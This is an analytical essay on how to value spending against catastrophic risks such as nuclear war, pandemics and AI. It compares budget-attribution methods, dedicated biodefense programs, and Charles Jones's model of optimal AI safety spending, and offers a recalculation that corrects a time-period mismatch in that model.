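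Nobody has measured the elasticity for either military or AI safety spending. The military elasticity could be far below 1. If the last billion dollars of defense spending removes no danger, even a slight benefit would make AI safety spending the better use of money. The AI safety elasticity could be negative if safety research mostly speeds up AI development.

Coefficient Giving offers some evidence on whether the AI safety field can use more money. It says that staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. This partly answers the commenter's complaint that there is nothing to buy, but the organization is naturally inclined to believe in its own grants, and its account doesn't show how much risk any of them removes.

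Chuzeville's model is more pessimistic about how fast the field can grow. In its main scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available in 2028 as OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders gain access to their wealth, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. The unused money adds up to about $20 billion by 2032. The model assumes these limits on what the field can use, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026. Even allowing for the model's stricter definition and for multi-year grants, either the limit is too low or funders are already giving money faster than the field can use it well. EA Crux Project takes a middle view, that money alone won't be enough but could transform the field within three to five years if some of it goes to training new researchers.

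A decision in Washington, such as whether to give CAISI the extra $17 million, doesn't require comparing totals. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk likewise starts from what the spending might achieve rather than a defense budget. With the same risks and a military elasticity of 1, which is probably generous to the military, adding $17 million to the defense budget would lower the 8 percent risk by about 0.00013 percentage points. To do as much good, CAISI would have to cut the 5 percent AI risk by about one part in 37,000. Whether it could depends on what it finds in its tests and whether AI companies act on the results.

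## Which benchmarks depend less on dividing the budget?

Analysts can avoid some of these disputes by not seeking a single figure for what a country spends to guard against a danger. They can report a range, study one decision at a time, look only at programs with one main purpose, or ignore past spending and estimate directly what prevention is worth.

### Reporting a range

If no mission subsidizes another, each mission's share of the budget falls between its incremental cost and its stand-alone cost. An analyst who reports both doesn't have to choose a rule for dividing the cost of shared equipment, and readers can see how much the choice matters. For US nuclear forces, Rumbaugh and Cohn's estimate, which is close to a stand-alone cost, was about twice Harrison and Montgomery's, which is roughly incremental. For defending the Persian Gulf around 1990, the highest estimate was more than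 100 times the lowest. A benchmark based on nuclear forces therefore depends much less on accounting choices than one based on defending the Gulf.

To calculate the range, the analyst has to estimate what two hypothetical forces would cost, one without the mission and one with only that mission. Readers may also undo the benefit of a range by taking its midpoint. With two missions, the midpoint is exactly the Shapley value ($25 billion in the example with limits of $10 billion and $40 billion), so they would again be using one particular rule to divide the budget.

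### Studying one decision

A government deciding whether to add or cancel one program can ignore costs that stay the same either way. Canceling the nuclear cruise missile for bombers would save the $1.5 billion requested for it in 2027, whatever share of the B-21 bomber's cost counts as nuclear. If a life is valued at $10 million and the missile has no other benefits, that year's spending breaks even if it cuts 1.5 in a million from the yearly chance of a war that would kill 100 million people.

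A funding decision can also reveal a limit on what the government thinks a program is worth. If legislators fund the missile in a separate vote, they value it at its cost or more, and if they reject it, they value it at less. But Congress rarely votes on one weapon alone, and one weapon's effect on the danger is even harder to estimate than that of the whole force.

Pandemics are an easier case because they have happened often enough to give a rough frequency. Shulman and Thornley consider a package that includes prototype vaccines and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 percent. Cutting that to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year ($16 trillion × 0.002).

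They estimate that the package would cost about $30 billion a year, so it would have to remove about 19 percent of the risk to break even. They think 20 percent is easily achievable. The margin is thin, but the calculation leaves out worse pandemics. It doesn't require dividing the existing health budget, because the money would be new.

The result still depends on what else the government does. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a World Bank estimate that bringing all countries' human and animal health systems up to minimal standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. That is about the same benefit as the $30 billion package for roughly a tenth of the yearly cost. If the World Bank is right, governments should do this first, which would leave less risk for the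 package to remove.

### Programs with one main purpose

A program that does only one thing has no other outputs to value, so nobody has to divide its cost. Missile silos and some defenses against biological attack are close to this.

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, separated such programs from the rest of the US civilian biodefense budget. They counted a program as solely biodefense if it focused entirely on deliberate biological threats to civilians. Examples include research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines and BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. A mixed program had at least one major biodefense element but also served other goals. For example, the Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals handle a surge of patients from any disaster.

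Of the $6.69 billion proposed for 2014, only $835 million, or 12 percent, was for programs devoted solely to biodefense. At $10 million per life, the smaller budget breaks even if it saves about 84 lives a year, and the full budget if it saves 669. The cost of defending against bioterrorism is probably somewhere between the two budgets, since the government would presumably spend less on some mixed programs if nobody feared an attack.

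Crystal Watson and Matthew Watson later widened the count from biodefense to health security, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and natural epidemics. Their *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (2017) put that year's total at $12.9 billion, more than half of it for work that helps against many hazards at once.

| Main purpose | Share of 2017 funding | $ billions |
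|---|---|---|
| Many hazards, and prevention of attacks | More than 50% | About 7.0 |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | About 20% | 2.6 |
| Bioterrorism | About 13% | 1.7 |
| Pandemic flu and emerging diseases | 10% | 1.3 |
| Chemical threats | About 3% | 0.4 |

The $1.3 billion in dedicated money can be counted in full as spending to avoid a pandemic, but it pays for only a small part of the country's protection. Part of the $7.0 billion also protects against pandemics, because a hospital that can handle a bombing can also handle more flu patients.

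Even classifying a program as "solely biodefense" takes judgment. The largest item in Sell and Watson's $835 million is $306 million for a Pentagon program whose work abroad includes disease surveillance, which should also catch natural outbreaks. Dedicated funding can also vary so much that a single year's figure is misleading. It fell from $2.8 billion in 2009 to $435 million in 2010, mostly because Congress provided $2.2 billion in 2009 for Project BioShield, a fund for drugs and vaccines against attacks, to be used over five years.

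Watson and Watson complained that the government had no systematic account of these programs. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Crystal Watson and colleagues, 2018) continued the unofficial series. Congress later required an official count of biodefense spending. The first, the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), put the 2023 request at $11.3 billion across 16 departments and agencies.

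This official count also depends on dividing budgets, the problem that dedicated programs were supposed to avoid. For mixed programs, officials estimated what percentage of the money was for biodefense. They then divided each program's biodefense money equally among the functions it served, such as preparedness and surveillance, so each function's share depends on how many they listed. They couldn't assign $2.9 billion to any function. Congress had also asked for a deterrence category, but OMB dropped it to reduce overlap with the others.

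Dedicated programs may also become less representative of US preparations. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the federal health department, still has some large ones. ASPR (2026) lists $825 million to $850 million a year for BioShield and just over $300 million for pandemic flu. But ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes planning that has expanded from known terrorist threats to include accidents and a wider range of new natural pathogens. A drug that works against many viruses may be a better purchase than one that works only against smallpox, but it is less useful as a benchmark because its cost has to be divided among more threats.

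Knowing what a program is for is also not enough to judge how well it works. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much the nearly $13 billion for health security had lowered the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

### Jones's model of AI risk

An analyst can avoid attribution entirely by asking how much a government should spend, rather than drawing conclusions from what it does spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this for the danger that AI could kill everyone.

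If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger would arrive within 20 years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans limited their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4 percent. If the danger from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison has the same weakness as a defense budget, because about 1.3 million Americans died despite the sacrifice, so 0.3 percent isn't the risk that the lost output removed.

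In the model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending,

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = elasticity × risk × value of life.

This is Parson's condition for the best budget, with the value of life measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

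His fuller version specifies how risk falls as spending rises. In simpler notation than his,

remaining risk = *R* × (1 − *f* + *f* × (1 − *h*)^*n*),

where *R* is the initial risk, *f* is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, *h* is the fraction of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate, and *n* is the total spending in years of GDP. His baseline is a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years, with *f* and *h* both 0.5. One year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

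With these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, usually because the risk was small or the spending didn't work well. These figures don't include any value for future generations.

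Gilson (2026) reports in an interview with Jones that one percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones says he can't give the exact right level of spending, but that it is far above the current level.

### A mismatch between years and decades

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's starting point. If removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 a person, then removing all of that risk over ten years is worth $10,000 a person each year, or about 12 percent of GDP. Yet the model gives 15.8 percent a year for removing only a third of the risk.

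The cause seems to be a mismatch of time periods, the problem that Posner's tsunami example illustrates. In the March 2025 draft, the equation for the best budget compares one year of lost consumption with the risk reduction from ten years of spending. Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the benefits a tenth as large relative to the costs. The table shows Jones's results and a recalculation that makes only this change, so the 20-year case counts 20 years of costs.

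| Assumptions | Jones, % of GDP a year | Recalculated, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | About 5 |
| 5% risk | – | 8.3 |
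| 10% risk | – | 15.8 |

Simple arithmetic confirms that optimal spending is zero in the baseline. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 a person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 a person. By a rough recalculation, optimal spending would also be zero in more than four fifths of the simulated runs.

This doesn't refute Jones's broader conclusion. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels of risk, the recalculated budget is still 8 to 16 percent of GDP. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still claims that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, but that claim now seems to require a higher risk than the one he started with.

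The model may also underestimate how much the first dollars could lower the risk. In the baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 9 million, which saves 37 American lives on average at $27 million each. The next $1 billion for a field as small as AI safety could easily lower the risk by more. To break even for the United States alone, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 3.3 million.

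Jones's simpler formula assumes a constant elasticity, which makes early dollars far more effective. If 1.8 percent is the share of one year's consumption to spend over the whole period, spending would be about $33 billion a year for ten years, or $17 billion a year for 20. Either amount is still several times what the world spends on AI safety. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. At $10 million per life, spending that much for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worth the cost.

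Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. In their baseline, society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent, even if the technology would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. They estimate the value of safety by comparing a risky future with one in which spending has made AI safe for certain. This measures the value of removing the whole danger but doesn't show what any particular budget would accomplish.

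### The same argument for other catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. This gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

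They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would lower the risk for the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the measures save an average of 181,500 American lives.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
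3. The benefit might come only after ten years, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if only their benefits are counted. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With a higher value per life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

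Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk has little evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is only about a twentieth of the total risk, but roughly $300 billion of their $320 billion in itemized costs is for biological threats. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 3 percent a century, or about 0.3 percent a decade. If the biological measures had to supply the whole reduction, they would have to remove about a third of that risk. Ord's figure covers pandemics that permanently destroy humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley believe that a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is more likely than that, and if they are right, the share would be smaller.

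A good result for the whole package also doesn't show that every part is worth buying. The nationwide wastewater monitoring network would cost about $122 billion over the decade, and AI safety would get at most $10 billion. One could easily pass the test while the other failed.

The test's result also depends on whose benefits it counts. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Each country acting alone would buy too little protection, as allies do in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory.

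### Whether open assumptions are an improvement

Critics can object that direct models replace uncertainty about attribution with uncertainty about risk and effectiveness, which may be worse. Estimates of US nuclear spending differ by a factor of about two, but in Jones's simulations the initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, and spending can remove anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the removable risk. He chose those ranges because he lacked better evidence.

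The reply is that a price inferred from a budget needs the same two inputs, which often go unstated. Lee's argument from the ratio of 8,000, for example, depends on an assumption about effectiveness that appears only in a footnote. Jones gives his equations and every input, so anyone can change the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent or find the problem with periods. This is an advantage because it makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make the inputs more accurate. Attribution can be open too, since CBO explains why it counts a quarter of the B-52's cost.

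Direct models also rely partly on revealed preference. US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Wages are better evidence than a defense budget because researchers can observe both the pay and the death rate in many occupations. But researchers usually measure what people would pay to avoid a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which comes to $1,000 at $10 million per life. Jones applies the same rate to a risk 100 times as large, for which the payment would be more than a year's income.
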